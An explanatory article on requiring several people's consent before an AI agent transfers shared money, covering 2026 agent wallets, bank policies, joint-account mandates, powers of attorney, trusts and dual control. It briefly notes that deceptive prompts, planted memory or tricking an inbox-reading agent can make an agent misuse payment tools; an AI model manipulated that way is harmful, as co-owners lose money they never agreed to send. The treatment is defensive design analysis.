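# Multi-party consent before AI agents transfer shared money or property

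## Shared money, several principals and an AI agent that can pay

Multi-party consent means that money or property can move only after more than one person has agreed. Banks and companies have long used it. Some joint accounts need two signatures, and many firms have one employee enter a payment and another release it. Some cryptocurrency holders use wallets that pay out only when a transaction has been signed with several keys. An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act as well as write, and by late 2026 some agents could make payments. When an agent serves several people who own money together, one of them can tell it to pay while another tells it not to, so its designers or the owners have to decide beforehand whose agreement it must wait for.

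### How an agent moves money

A language model produces text and can't make a payment by itself, so developers give it a tool, a program that accepts a payment request in a fixed form (from which account, how much, to whom) and passes it on. A bank or card network then carries out the payment. For cryptocurrency, this is done by a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common. Shared standards have made it easier to connect models to these systems. For example, the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic developed, lets a model connect directly to a business's own systems, as Fortune (2025) explained when OpenAI first put a checkout inside ChatGPT.

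*Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, gives a typical case. A user asks an agent to book a holiday in Argentina below a certain price, using whichever card earns the most rewards. The agent searches several sites, watches the prices, goes through the checkout, picks the card and starts the payment. No one has to look at the purchase again unless the designers have included a step for that.

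An agent can pay in several ways. Card networks have announced single-purpose tokens that stand in for the card number and let the customer set spending limits. Open banking, which gives outside firms access to a bank account with the holder's permission, lets an agent start a transfer straight from one account to another. A pre-funded wallet contains a fixed budget that the agent can spend without asking anyone. These limits cap the damage a bad payment can do, but they don't take account of whose money it is. If one spouse sets a limit of £500, the agent can still spend £500 that belongs to the other.

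### What agents could pay for in late 2026

The most prominent product, a wallet for the agents in ChatGPT, required a person to approve each purchase. OpenAI announced it on 13 November 2026, first for Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and that requires a security check for every purchase. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) sets out the steps. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which also records what the user authorised. The card network supplies a token, so the charge goes to the card without the agent or the shop seeing the real number.

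Few people in the business expect approval of every purchase to last. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expected most agent purchases to need customer approval at first, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) raised the prospect of coding agents that buy computing services on their own within limits the user sets. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues for dropping the approval requirement because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. That argument may be right for one person's shopping, but it is much weaker when a second owner has not yet heard about the payment.

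Large US banks were restricting outside AI agents' access to customers' accounts. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reported that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on 13 October that the bank was blocking such agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes a similar policy at Citi, which bars third-party agents from logging in or carrying out transactions but lets customers share limited, read-only information with certain providers. Bank of America told CNBC that a human should approve money leaving an account, and that it would keep its own restriction while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the bank had also emailed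 customers to warn that, subject to consumer protection law, they could be responsible for what an AI assistant does if they give it a password.

*Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reports that banks were detecting agents inside customers' accounts. The agents generally had the customer's login and permission, but their access broke the bank's rules. Many banks could not tell whether the customer wanted what the agent was doing. The scale of the problem is uncertain, because Mills relied on unnamed sources and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

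The banks had concerns besides security. According to Albu, US lenders had told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. JPMorgan was building its own automatic cash-management service, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The refusals show what the banks would not allow in October 2026, but they are rather poor evidence of how often agents make incorrect payments.

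A ban on outside agents does not resolve a dispute between two people who share an account. An agent with read-only access can still prepare a transfer for one of them to send manually. An agent that logs in with one holder's password looks to the bank like that holder, even if the other holder gave the instruction. UK and EU rules require payment providers to confirm a user's identity with two independent elements, such as a password and a fingerprint, but Freshfields points out that the rules were not written with non-human payers in mind. Even a perfect check would confirm only the user's identity, not the consent of someone else who may own half the money.

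### Maya and Tom

In a hypothetical case, Maya and Tom have separated but still hold £60,000 in a joint savings account at a British bank, and one AI agent manages it for both of them. They set the agent up together, either can give it instructions, and it can start transfers through open banking. Tom tells it to send £20,000 to his builder. Maya sees the request and tells it not to.

Tom could have sent the agent the same message in two different situations. In one, he is renovating a flat that he bought after the separation, and Maya never agreed to spend the savings on it. In the other, they agreed in writing last spring that each could take £20,000 for new housing, Maya has already taken hers from another account, and she is now angry about something else.

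Maya and Tom are the agent's *principals*, the people on whose behalf and authority it acts. They are also *co-owners*, since each has a property right in the money. The payment is a *contested transfer* because one co-owner disputes it. An *approver* is anyone whose consent counts towards allowing a transfer. Approvers are often co-owners, but the couple could also name someone else, such as their accountant. An *approval* is recorded consent to one specified transfer, here £20,000 to this builder from this account. An *approval rule* sets which approvals are enough.

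*Consent* is the free and informed agreement that an approval is meant to show. An approval can be recorded without that agreement. Maya might tap "approve" because she wrongly believes the builder is mending the roof of the house she and Tom still share, or because Tom is standing over her. Tom might also tap it himself on her old phone.

Last, a *payment gate* is software outside the AI model that checks for the necessary approvals before money can move. It is kept separate because people can persuade a model to make payments it shouldn't. Freshfields includes among the new risks deceptive prompts that make an agent misuse its tools and false material that an attacker plants in its memory. Whatever reasons Tom gives, the gate allows a payment only if the approvals required by the rule are present, though checking for them has its own difficulties. The security check in ChatGPT Wallet works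 as a payment gate with a single approver.

### Whose money it is and who may send it

Owning money is different from having the authority to give instructions about it that a bank or an agent will act on. Maya and Tom both own the savings, but the terms of the account determine whether the bank will take an instruction from only one of them. The law has separate rules on which co-owners must agree. If the account were in Tom's name alone, the bank would act on his instructions even if half the money were Maya's. Their accountant could have authority to release payments without owning any of the money.

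Tom's part-ownership of the money does not entitle him to send it alone, and the bank's willingness to let him do so does not mean he is spending only his own share, so neither is enough to justify his request. His case sounds better than it is because £20,000 is less than half of £60,000. An agent that takes either holder's word would also have sent the whole £60,000.

Most work on agent payments concerns a different problem, the gap between what a user wanted and what the agent bought. Wagman writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge" and gives the example of an agent that keeps to a family's holiday budget but books flights for the wrong weekend. Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses part of this problem with mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user asked for and approved. A signed mandate from Tom would prove that he wanted the builder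 paid, which nobody disputes.

### Three ways the agent could respond

If the agent obeys whoever asks, it pays the builder his £20,000 within minutes. That is the right result if the couple had agreed to the payment. If they had not, Maya finds the balance down from £60,000 to £40,000, and a builder who has already bought materials will not readily give the money back. Her objection has no effect because it came after Tom's request. But the agent obeys her too, so she can send the remaining £40,000 to her own account. Each of them therefore has a reason to empty the shared account before the other does.

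It is also unclear who would reimburse Maya. Freshfields suggests that UK regulators might borrow from the rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The victim's bank must usually refund the victim, up to £85,000, and splits the cost evenly with the receiving bank. Nobody tricked Tom, though, so similar rules would not obviously help Maya. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported. That would not obviously help Maya either, since the agent did what one of its principals told it to.

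Suppose instead that the agent obeys neither of them and makes no transfers from the savings while the money is in dispute. The £20,000 stays where it is, but the agent won't pay £900 for a new boiler in the house they both still own, even though both of them want to pay it. Tom may also be able to log in to the bank and send the £20,000 himself. An approval rule that exists only in the agent doesn't bind him unless the bank holds him to the same rule.

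The last option is for the agent to require approval from both Tom and Maya. It sends Tom's request to Maya and waits for her answer. The boiler payment goes ahead because both say yes. If Tom had no right to the £20,000, Maya's refusal protects her share, but if he did, it keeps him from money he is entitled to spend. Her silence has the same effect. This power to stop a transfer by refusing or not answering is a *veto*. Maya may use it because she thinks the payment is wrong, or to bargain, for example by offering to approve the payment if Tom lets her have the car. If Tom then rejects every use of the money that she proposes, they have reached a *deadlock*, in which no transfer can get both approvals.

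### Four measures for comparing approval rules

A transfer is *wrongful* here if the co-owners' property rights, or an agreement between them, do not allow it, and *rightful* if they do. The agent will often be unable to tell which it has in front of it. A court might say months later. A fair comparison of approval rules therefore looks at how each rule does across both kinds of transfer, on four measures:

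- *wrongful transfers stopped*;
- *rightful transfers blocked*;
- *time lost*, from the request to the payment, on transfers that do go through;
- *power given to a refuser*, meaning what an approver can gain by withholding a yes, beyond the protection of his or her own property.

For Tom's £20,000 the three responses compare as follows.

| The agent's rule | If the transfer is wrongful | If the transfer is rightful | Time lost | Power given to a refuser |
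|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey whoever asks | Goes through | Goes through | Minutes | None |
| Obey neither during a dispute | Stopped, unless Tom pays by hand | Blocked, unless Tom pays by hand | Until the dispute ends | High: one objection freezes the whole account |
| Require both | Stopped if Maya withholds approval | Blocked if Maya withholds approval | Until Maya answers | High: Maya can ask for something in return |

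A rule should be judged by the rightful transfers it blocks as well as the wrongful ones it stops, because an agent that never paid anybody would stop every wrongful transfer. The harm from a delay depends heavily on what the money is for. Delaying a transfer between savings accounts by two weeks does almost no harm, but a builder who has waited two weeks for a deposit may have taken another job. A payment that arrives after that is better counted as blocked.

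The power given to a refuser is the hardest of the four to observe. If Tom gives up the car to get Maya's approval, the agent's records show only two approvals, a short delay and a payment to a builder.

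## Which co-owners must agree: joint accounts, joint powers of attorney and trusts

Nearly all the approval rules that banks and courts use for shared money take one of four forms: any one person may act, all must act together, a majority may act, or the rule varies with the kind or size of the decision. Tom's £20,000 payment goes through if either of the couple may act, but not if both must. Majority rule also stops it, because a majority of two is two, unless the couple add a third approver, such as their accountant, who then has the deciding vote. If the rule varies, the result depends on which payments the couple decided should need both of them, and a payment of a third of the balance probably would.

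### "Either to sign" and "both to sign"

In Britain, the holders of a joint account each sign a mandate, often as part of the application form, that sets who must approve transactions (Suffolk Building Society, *You and Your Joint Account*, 2022). An "either to sign" mandate lets any one holder instruct the bank, while "both to sign" requires every holder to authorise each transaction. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme advises that "several", "any" or "either" lets one signatory use the account alone, while "joint", "both", "all" and in some cases "any two" do not.

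Cavaglieri's *Best joint bank accounts 2026*, a guide from the consumer organisation Which?, compares 16 British banks and building societies. All of them offer either-to-sign mandates, but only some offer both-to-sign. Under an either-to-sign mandate, Maya could lose more than her share of the £60,000. If the account has an overdraft, either holder can increase it without the other's permission, and the bank can pursue either of them for the debt.

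A both-to-sign mandate protects her better but makes the account harder to use. Lloyds Bank warns business partners that needing two signatures on everything "can be inconvenient". Jordan International Bank's *Joint Account Application Form* allows joint holders a debit card only if they have an either-to-sign mandate. At NatWest and Royal Bank of Scotland, Cavaglieri reports, any one holder can tell the bank to accept only instructions from all of them together. Every instruction must then be in writing and signed by everyone, and the holders lose their debit cards and their telephone, mobile and online banking. An agent that sends payments through the bank's online systems would presumably lose its access too. If Maya and Tom require both signatures on an account at either of these banks, they probably can't have an agent make payments from it.

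Even a both-to-sign mandate works only if the bank's staff and software follow it. In the Queen's Bench Division case *Catlin v. Cyprus Finance Corporation (London) Ltd* (1982), the bank had a mandate to honour instructions signed by both holders, but it debited the account on one holder's instructions.

### Whether US banks enforce a two-signature rule

Two of the largest US banks reserve the right to ignore a multiple-signature requirement. Under Chase's *Deposit Account Agreement and Privacy Notice* (2026), the bank need not comply with one on a personal or business account, even if the customer's signature card specifies it. The agreement treats the requirement as being for the customer's "internal control purposes only". Bank of America's *Deposit Agreement and Disclosures* (2025) has a similar term that expressly covers electronic transfers as well as cheques and disclaims liability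 if the bank pays on one person's approval. These banks may want a human to approve money leaving a joint account, but their terms require the approval of only one account holder.

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial dealings that US states enact with variations, starts from the opposite position. Under section 3-403(b), as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 3-403* sets it out, if an organisation needs more than one person to sign, its signature is unauthorised when any required signature is missing. The Virginia Bankers Association's *Dual-Signature Checking Accounts* (2016) explains that a cheque with a missing signature is therefore not "properly payable", so the bank must put the money back even if it was not negligent.

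That is a considerable risk for banks, because their machines process hundreds of cheques a minute and nobody compares most of the signatures. Some banks therefore refuse to open two-signature accounts, and others charge extra to inspect the cheques by hand. Others, including Chase and Bank of America, write contracts under which one signature is enough. The association notes that the Code allows this as long as the contract doesn't limit the bank's duties of good faith and ordinary care. A US bank regulator's advice page, *My account requires two signatures to pay a check*, therefore tells customers that the bank "may be liable for the loss" and refers them to their deposit agreement.

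Section 3-403(b) might not protect Maya and Tom even if they banked in the United States and their contract did not change it. The section applies to "an organization". The official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version, extends it to a husband and wife who must both sign, but only because an older definition of "organization" included "two or more persons having a joint or common interest". In a state with a narrower definition, the comment's reasoning would not hold. New York's provision with the same number is older and concerns signing through an agent (New York State Senate, *Signature by Authorized Representative*, 2014).

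The section also has limited relevance because few AI agents will write cheques. It belongs to Article 3, which governs negotiable instruments such as cheques and excludes payment orders under Article 4A, as the National Consumer Law Center's *Uniform Commercial Code Provisions on Checking* (2019) shows.

In *Bank Liability for Funds Transfer Via eBanking*, Burnett answers a question about a bank that opened a joint account for a customer and her adult daughter and recorded that withdrawals needed two signatures. The mother already had internet banking, and the bank had not blocked it for the new account, so one person could transfer the money online. Burnett answered that the bank's liability would depend on its contracts. An AI agent could get around a two-signature rule the same way, so to be binding, the rule has to cover every way of moving the money.

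### Attorneys who must act together

In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney lets a person, the donor, appoint others to make decisions on the donor's behalf, including after the donor loses the mental capacity to make them. These attorneys can approve transfers of the donor's money and need not own any of it. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets the donor appoint them in three ways. Attorneys appointed "jointly" must all agree, so one refusal stops a transfer. Attorneys appointed "jointly and severally" can act together or alone, so one can make a transfer even if another refuses. The donor can also require them to agree on some matters and let them act alone on the rest. If the donor doesn't choose, the law treats the appointment as joint.

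A joint appointment depends on every attorney remaining able to act. In the High Court's *Miles & Anor v The Public Guardian* (2015), Mr Justice Nugee considered what happens when one of two attorneys dies. The survivor carries on if the donor appointed them jointly and severally, but loses the power to act if she appointed them jointly. Any replacement named in the document then takes over without the survivor, and if the donor named nobody, the whole power ends. Bankruptcy, loss of capacity or resignation has the same effect as death.

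The donor did trust the survivor, but only in combination with someone else. A barrister in the case described two joint attorneys as "a unit", and neither ever had authority to act alone. If the survivor could continue alone, the appointment would lose its built-in check, perhaps at a time when the donor could no longer object.

The mixed form has the same weakness in its joint part. Mrs Miles let her attorneys act separately except on the sale of her home and transactions above £10,000, an arrangement Nugee thought fairly typical. If one attorney had died, the other could have paid her bills but not sold the house, so her solicitor included a clause reappointing the survivor to act alone. A lower court struck out the clause, and Nugee restored it apart from a few confusing words. He also approved a clearer model, in which the two act jointly on the large decisions while both are able and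 willing, the remaining one then acts alone, and a named third person takes over if neither can.

Donors have less freedom in other respects, because the Court of Protection held in *Re Public Guardian's Severance Applications* (2023) that the Act's three forms are the only ones available. A donor can't bind the attorneys to majority decisions, or appoint them jointly and severally while making one attorney's decision final. Mr Justice Hayden had some sympathy for an earlier judge, who found it "virtually eccentric" that someone with four attorneys had no option between requiring all four to act together and letting each act alone. That judge also pointed out that the general law of agency lets a principal give power to a quorum. The restriction comes from this one statute, so it need not stop Maya and Tom from choosing a majority rule for their agent.

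One of the donors whose cases Hayden heard had tried to put one attorney in charge of his business interests and his wife in charge of everything personal. The judge held that a single document could not do this, although two separate powers could. He doubted that the split would work well in any case, because personal care might have to be paid for from the business assets. A joint savings account would present the same difficulty, because every bill Tom can pay alone leaves less money for the decisions he and Maya must make together.

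### Trustees who disagree

Trustees hold property for the benefit of other people. Under English law they must act unanimously unless the trust deed allows otherwise, so one trustee can block a transfer that all the others want. The trustees in the 2015 case *Fielden v Christie-Miller* called this the "unanimity" principle (described in the law firm Boodle Hatfield's *Proprietary estoppel claim against trustees*, 2017).

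Section 703 of the Uniform Trust Code, another American model law, reverses the default. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Cotrustees*, trustees who can't reach a unanimous decision may act by majority. If a trustee's place falls vacant, the remaining trustees can carry on, unlike joint attorneys under the English rule. Two trustees who disagree have no majority, and the West Virginia Legislature's *Cotrustees* lets a court decide for them.

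An outvoted trustee gets protection from liability. Under the version published by the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, a trustee who takes no part in an action is generally not liable for it. A trustee who joins in at the majority's direction is also not liable if she told a co-trustee in writing, by the time of the action, that she disagreed. Vermont's version, in FindLaw's *Vermont Statutes Title 14 A. Trusts, § 703. Cotrustees*, removes this second protection if the action is a serious breach of trust. Both states also require each trustee to take reasonable care to prevent certain breaches by the others, even if she has objected in writing.

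This protection suits trustees better than co-owners. An outvoted trustee mainly needs to know that the beneficiaries can't make her pay for a decision she opposed. If Maya were outvoted, she would lose her own savings, and a record of her dissent wouldn't replace them. If she and Tom made their accountant a third approver, and any two of the three could approve a transfer, Tom and the accountant could spend her half without her consent.

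The section of Scotland's 2024 legislation headed *Making of decision* refines the majority rule. By default, a decision needs a majority of the trustees who are able to make it, which leaves out anyone who is incapable, can't be traced or might have a personal interest in the decision. An agent's approval rule could sensibly provide for the first two cases. Excluding people with a personal interest would not work for Maya and Tom, because each has a stake in every payment from the account, so neither could vote.

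Even when a majority of trustees can decide, they may have to consult the minority first. In *Staechelin & Ors v ACLBDD Holdings Ltd & Ors* (2019), a Court of Appeal case, two of three trustees had agreed to pay an art dealer $10 million for his part in the sale of a Gauguin for $210 million. The trust deed allowed majority decisions and let any one trustee carry out routine tasks such as signing cheques. The trustees argued that two of them could not decide without at least informing the third. *Lewin on Trusts*, a leading textbook, also argued that every trustee should have the chance to take part.

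The dealer still won. Lord Justice Lewison distinguished a trust's internal governance from its dealings with good-faith outsiders, and this deed expressly excused outsiders from checking the trustees' authority. Maya may face a similar problem with Tom's builder, even if she can prove that nobody consulted her. Under a majority rule, the payment gate should therefore send the request to every approver before it counts the answers.

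### A rule table for Maya and Tom

The mixed form best suits a couple who need to keep a household running while they disagree about other matters. The agent's payment gate could store it as a short table. The figures here are only examples.

| Decision | Who must approve | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to listed household payees (mortgage lender, energy supplier, plumber), up to £1,500 a month in total | Either | The agent notifies the other person |
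| Any other payment, including any transfer to an account that only one of them owns | Both | Each sees the payee and the amount |
| Any change to this table, its limits, its payees or its approvers | Both | The old table applies until both approve |

The £900 boiler payment now needs only one of them to agree, provided the plumber is on the list, and the £20,000 payment needs both. The limit is a monthly total because Tom could otherwise send the builder twenty payments of £1,000. The first line lists payees rather than purposes because a gate can check an account number but not whose roof a builder is repairing.

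The last line protects the other two by preventing either person from changing the table alone. Otherwise, Tom could add his builder to the household list, raise the limit to £20,000 and make the payment on his own approval, and every step would pass the gate's checks. A rule that requires two people's consent is only effective if one person can't change it alone. NatWest guards against this in club and society accounts by requiring two existing signatories to sign any amendment to the mandate. If a new signatory's signature counted, one member could appoint a friend and the two of them could override everyone else.

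Requiring both to agree to changes gives each of them leverage over the other. If the mortgage payment rises above the limit, Maya can refuse to raise the limit until Tom gives her something in return. The couple can reduce this risk by agreeing on expected increases when they write the table. They might also let either of them tighten the rules alone, as NatWest and Royal Bank of Scotland do, though that power needs its own limits once a dispute begins.

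The table also needs a provision for when a co-owner can't answer. Nugee's model clause is a useful start, but it was written for attorneys. When a joint holder dies, the money usually passes to the survivor, according to Cavaglieri, so after Maya's death Tom could reasonably approve payments alone. If Maya lost mental capacity, she would still own her share, and her own attorney should take her place as approver. Many banks in England and Wales may freeze the account if she hasn't appointed an attorney. In Nugee's clause, "unwilling" refers to an attorney who gives up the role. If the gate also counted refusing a particular payment as being unwilling, Tom would gain sole control whenever Maya refused one.

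Maya and Tom should write the table together before any dispute arises, because no default is neutral between them. When the governing document doesn't set a rule, English trustees and attorneys must agree unanimously, but trustees in Vermont can act by majority. An agent that filled a gap in the table with its own idea of fairness would be deciding whose wishes prevail. It can suggest a draft, but it shouldn't be able to put one into force.

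The developer's job is to supply a form that contains only rules the gate can apply. In the case Hayden decided, one donor had written that decisions "should be made by a majority", and the court had to work out whether "should" was an order or a wish. Hayden let her wording stand and blamed the ambiguity on the official form, whose language differed from the statute's. The form's defaults matter even more than its wording. A government consultation quoted in the judgment found that about 90% of people did nothing more complex than name their attorneys and give them authority. If couples behave the same way with agents, most will keep whichever rule the developer has preselected.

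The table binds only the agent, not the bank, so the couple would be better off with two accounts. The agent would run a small account for bills, which either of them could sign for, and the rest of the savings would go in an account that requires both signatures. The couple would probably have to sign for the large payments themselves, on paper at some banks. At a US bank with terms like Chase's, either of them could withdraw money alone even from the second account.

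## Dual control in banks and companies

Maya and Tom would struggle to find an online account that requires two people for each payment, but some banks have offered this to business customers since at least 2009. Under *dual control*, one person enters a payment and a different person must release it. Banks also call this maker-checker, after the two roles.

### How a payment goes through

Wollman (2014), in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*, a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, describes the version that BancorpSouth ran on its online banking platform. With a log added, the steps are:

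1. The first user logs in with her own username and password and enters the payee, the account and the amount.
2. The platform stores the order in a separate queue as "pending". The bank has not received it, and no money has moved.
3. A second authorised user logs in with a different username and password, reviews the order and approves it. Without that approval, the order stays in the queue.
4. The platform sends the approved order to the bank, which pays it. The log keeps both names and both times.

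The queue is a payment gate because it holds each payment until a second user approves it, whatever the first user wants. An auditor can use the log to find out who entered a bad payment and who released it, but the log doesn't stop the payment. One user can enter a payment in the morning and the other can release it in the afternoon, so the delay is usually a few hours.

### Separation of duties and independence

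Dual control applies a broader principle, *separation of duties*, which means dividing work so that no one person can both take money and hide the theft. A bookkeeper who can add a supplier to the firm's records, enter its invoices, release the payments and reconcile the bank statement could pay an invented supplier for years. Dual control takes away only her power to release payments, so the firm should also have somebody else reconcile the statements. It should also keep her from managing user accounts, because she could create a second user and release her own payments, much as Tom could have rewritten the rule table if one person had been able to change it.

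The second check also has to be independent of the first. The two users need separate passwords at minimum, and the second user also needs information that did not come from the first. Pfeiffer (2020), writing about medication safety, defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. A manager who only reads a pending payment that the bookkeeper entered has used one source. Comparing it with the invoice adds a second, unless the bookkeeper also supplied the invoice, since a forged invoice would match the payment. Comparing the payment's account number with the one the supplier gave when it signed its contract would be a better check.

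Lastly, the second user must be able to say no. If a junior clerk releases whatever the finance director enters, the director is in practice acting alone, even if the clerk has a separate password and reads the invoices.

### The $440,000 wire to Cyprus

Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company, held property buyers' money until their purchases closed and then wired it to the sellers. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered four protections for the account: passwords, software that recognised employees' computers, a daily limit on wires, and dual control. Choice turned down the limit and dual control, and signed a waiver saying it understood the risk. Two of its employees could each send wires alone.

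In November 2009, one of Choice's underwriters warned it about criminals who used infected emails to capture passwords and then wired money abroad. Jim Payne, a director at Choice, asked the bank whether it could limit foreign wires. A bank employee replied that it couldn't block only foreign wires and that "the solution is dual control". Jim Payne declined again. He wrote that a colleague, Paige Payne, was often alone in the office and that dual control "would be really tough unless we all shared pass words".

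An employee later fell for such an email. The virus gave the attacker her login and a way to imitate her computer, which also defeated the recognition software. On 17 March 2010 the attacker ordered a wire of $440,000 to a bank in Cyprus. The memo line read "invoice:equipment", an odd purchase for an escrow company. BancorpSouth's staff sent the money without questioning it, because their job was to route orders that had already passed the security checks. Attempts to recover the money failed, and Choice sued.

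Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers wire transfers by businesses, normally makes the bank bear the loss from orders the customer didn't authorise. The loss shifts to the customer if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed both the procedure and any written instructions from the customer in good faith. In the current wording, which Minnesota Statutes' *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* reproduces, a weaker procedure also counts as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable one and expressly agreed to be bound by payments made under it.

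The case therefore depended heavily on dual control, the protection that Choice had refused. Wollman accepted that by 2010 passwords and device recognition may not have been enough on their own, but dual control provided the security they lacked. To send a wire, a thief would have needed a second, separate set of login details, and two employees of one company were unlikely to fall for the same email. Even a failed attempt would have alerted Choice, because it would have left a pending payment that nobody there had entered.

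The court did not accept Payne's reason for refusing. Paige Payne had no authority to send wires, so she couldn't have sent one alone under either system. The two employees with that authority worked full time. Choice generally knew its closing dates in advance and could have authorised more people if it needed more cover. The court left Choice to bear the loss and allowed the bank to pursue Choice for legal fees.

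Banks sometimes lose these cases. Two years earlier, in *Patco*, another federal appeals court had found a bank's procedures commercially unreasonable and ruled for the customer, according to ECLR's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014).

The ruling also helps explain why a two-signature rule can be worthless at one bank while dual control works at another. BancorpSouth had agreed to offer dual control and enforced it through its software. Under Chase's agreement, the bank need not follow a two-signature requirement, and Article 4A doesn't oblige a bank to follow an instruction that conflicts with its agreement with the customer. A business that wants two people to approve its wires should therefore buy the bank's own dual-control service. Maya and Tom couldn't rely on the case even if they banked in the United States, because a separate federal statute governs consumers'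 transfers.

### How often a second person catches a mistake

The court's argument was about stolen passwords. Dual control is also meant to catch honest mistakes and dishonest employees, which requires the second user to notice that something is wrong. Researchers have studied this kind of checking closely in hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it.

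The evidence for double-checking is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, rated three of them good, and found little compelling evidence that double-checking reduces errors. One of the good studies, which followed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were less than half as high when nurses double-checked. Another was a simulation in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug for 43 pairs of nurses to find. In the double-checking group, 33% caught the wrong dose and all caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% in the single-checking group. But the sample was so small that chance could explain the difference on doses, and the two groups were handling different drugs. The third good study measured only whether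 nurses followed the double-checking rule.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, goes further and argues that hospitals should stop making double-checks compulsory. Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of the doses, but nurses carried out independent ones only 1% of the time. In 93% of cases they shared information as they went, for example by telling the second nurse which drug to expect. Where the policy required a double-check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses did one and 71 when they didn't. Voluntary checks looked more useful. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't need it, there were 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 when they didn't, perhaps because they asked for help when they had a reason to.

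The team then tested properly independent checks in a randomised simulation with 82 nurses. Nurses working alone caught 66% of the planted errors, while pairs checking separately caught 78%. Only nurses with at least five years' experience did better in pairs. Westbrook blames social loafing, people's tendency to put less effort into a shared task, and reports that individual nurses caught fewer errors when they knew a colleague was also checking.

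If each nurse in a pair misses 34% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error about 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34), so the pair should catch about 88%. The pairs actually caught 78%, either because the nurses tried less hard or because some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

### What carries over to payments

Nurses can skip a double-check, but payment software can make the check mandatory. In the studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses' compliance ranged from 52% to 97%. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, traced the lapses to interruptions, heavy workloads, a low sense of risk and the lack of a second nurse. None of these would let a payment skip the check, because an order stays in the queue until someone releases it.

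But the software can't make the second user think, and most payment screens prime that user just as the nurses primed each other. The payee and amount are already filled in, so the user only has to press a button. A firm could instead have the second user type in the amount and account number from the invoice, without seeing the first entry, and let the software compare the two entries. That would be tedious for every payment but reasonable for large ones or new payees.

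The hospital figures may also be too optimistic for payments. The simulation offered 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses, but a clerk might release hundreds of correct payments before seeing a bad one, and would probably pay less attention. The nurses were also looking for accidental errors, whereas a thief tries to make the payment look right. But most payments can wait while someone phones the supplier, and a patient in pain often can't wait. The 78% is not a safe estimate for any payment system, but there is probably a similar gap between a nominal second check and an independent one.

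### When the two users work together

Dual control offers little protection if the person who enters the payment and the person who releases it are stealing together. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against the organisations they worked for. The association's members investigated the cases between January 2024 and September 2025. Losses were much higher when more people took part.

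| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million |

ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can get around controls together. That is plausible, but the causation could also run the other way, since a large fraud may need more people. The sample contains only frauds that somebody discovered and investigated, so it leaves out thefts that a second approver prevented and conspiracies that remain hidden. The report also can't show how much dual control saves, because dual control isn't one of the 18 controls it tracks.

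Other employees made up 48% of the accomplices, and suppliers, whom a second approver would never see, made up 29%. If a supplier inflates its invoice and pays a manager to accept it, the payment will match the paperwork. Managers can also bypass a control without an accomplice. Investigators named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases, and a lack of controls in 33%. If a director can switch off dual control for an urgent payment, the control is weaker in practice than in the firm's written policy.

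### When an AI agent enters the payment

An agent can do the first user's work by reading invoices and entering payments for people to release, but it shouldn't count as one of the two people. If a bookkeeper tells the agent to pay a supplier and then releases the payment herself, the log shows two users, but only one person has agreed. The payment gate should record whose instruction the agent followed and block that person from releasing the payment. If the agent acted on an emailed invoice without any instruction, nobody has agreed to the payment yet, so a large one should need two people to release it.

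The agent's login should only allow it to enter payments. This is hard to arrange because assistants often have access to their users' email. If the bank emails one-time codes to the manager who releases payments, an agent that reads her inbox has both sets of credentials, and so does anyone who tricks the agent. For the same reason, an email saying "approved" is poor evidence that she approved a payment. New York State Senate's *Security Procedure*, the state's definition for Article 4A, says that requiring an order to come from a known email address is not by itself a security procedure. A payment gate should apply at least as strict a standard to approvals.

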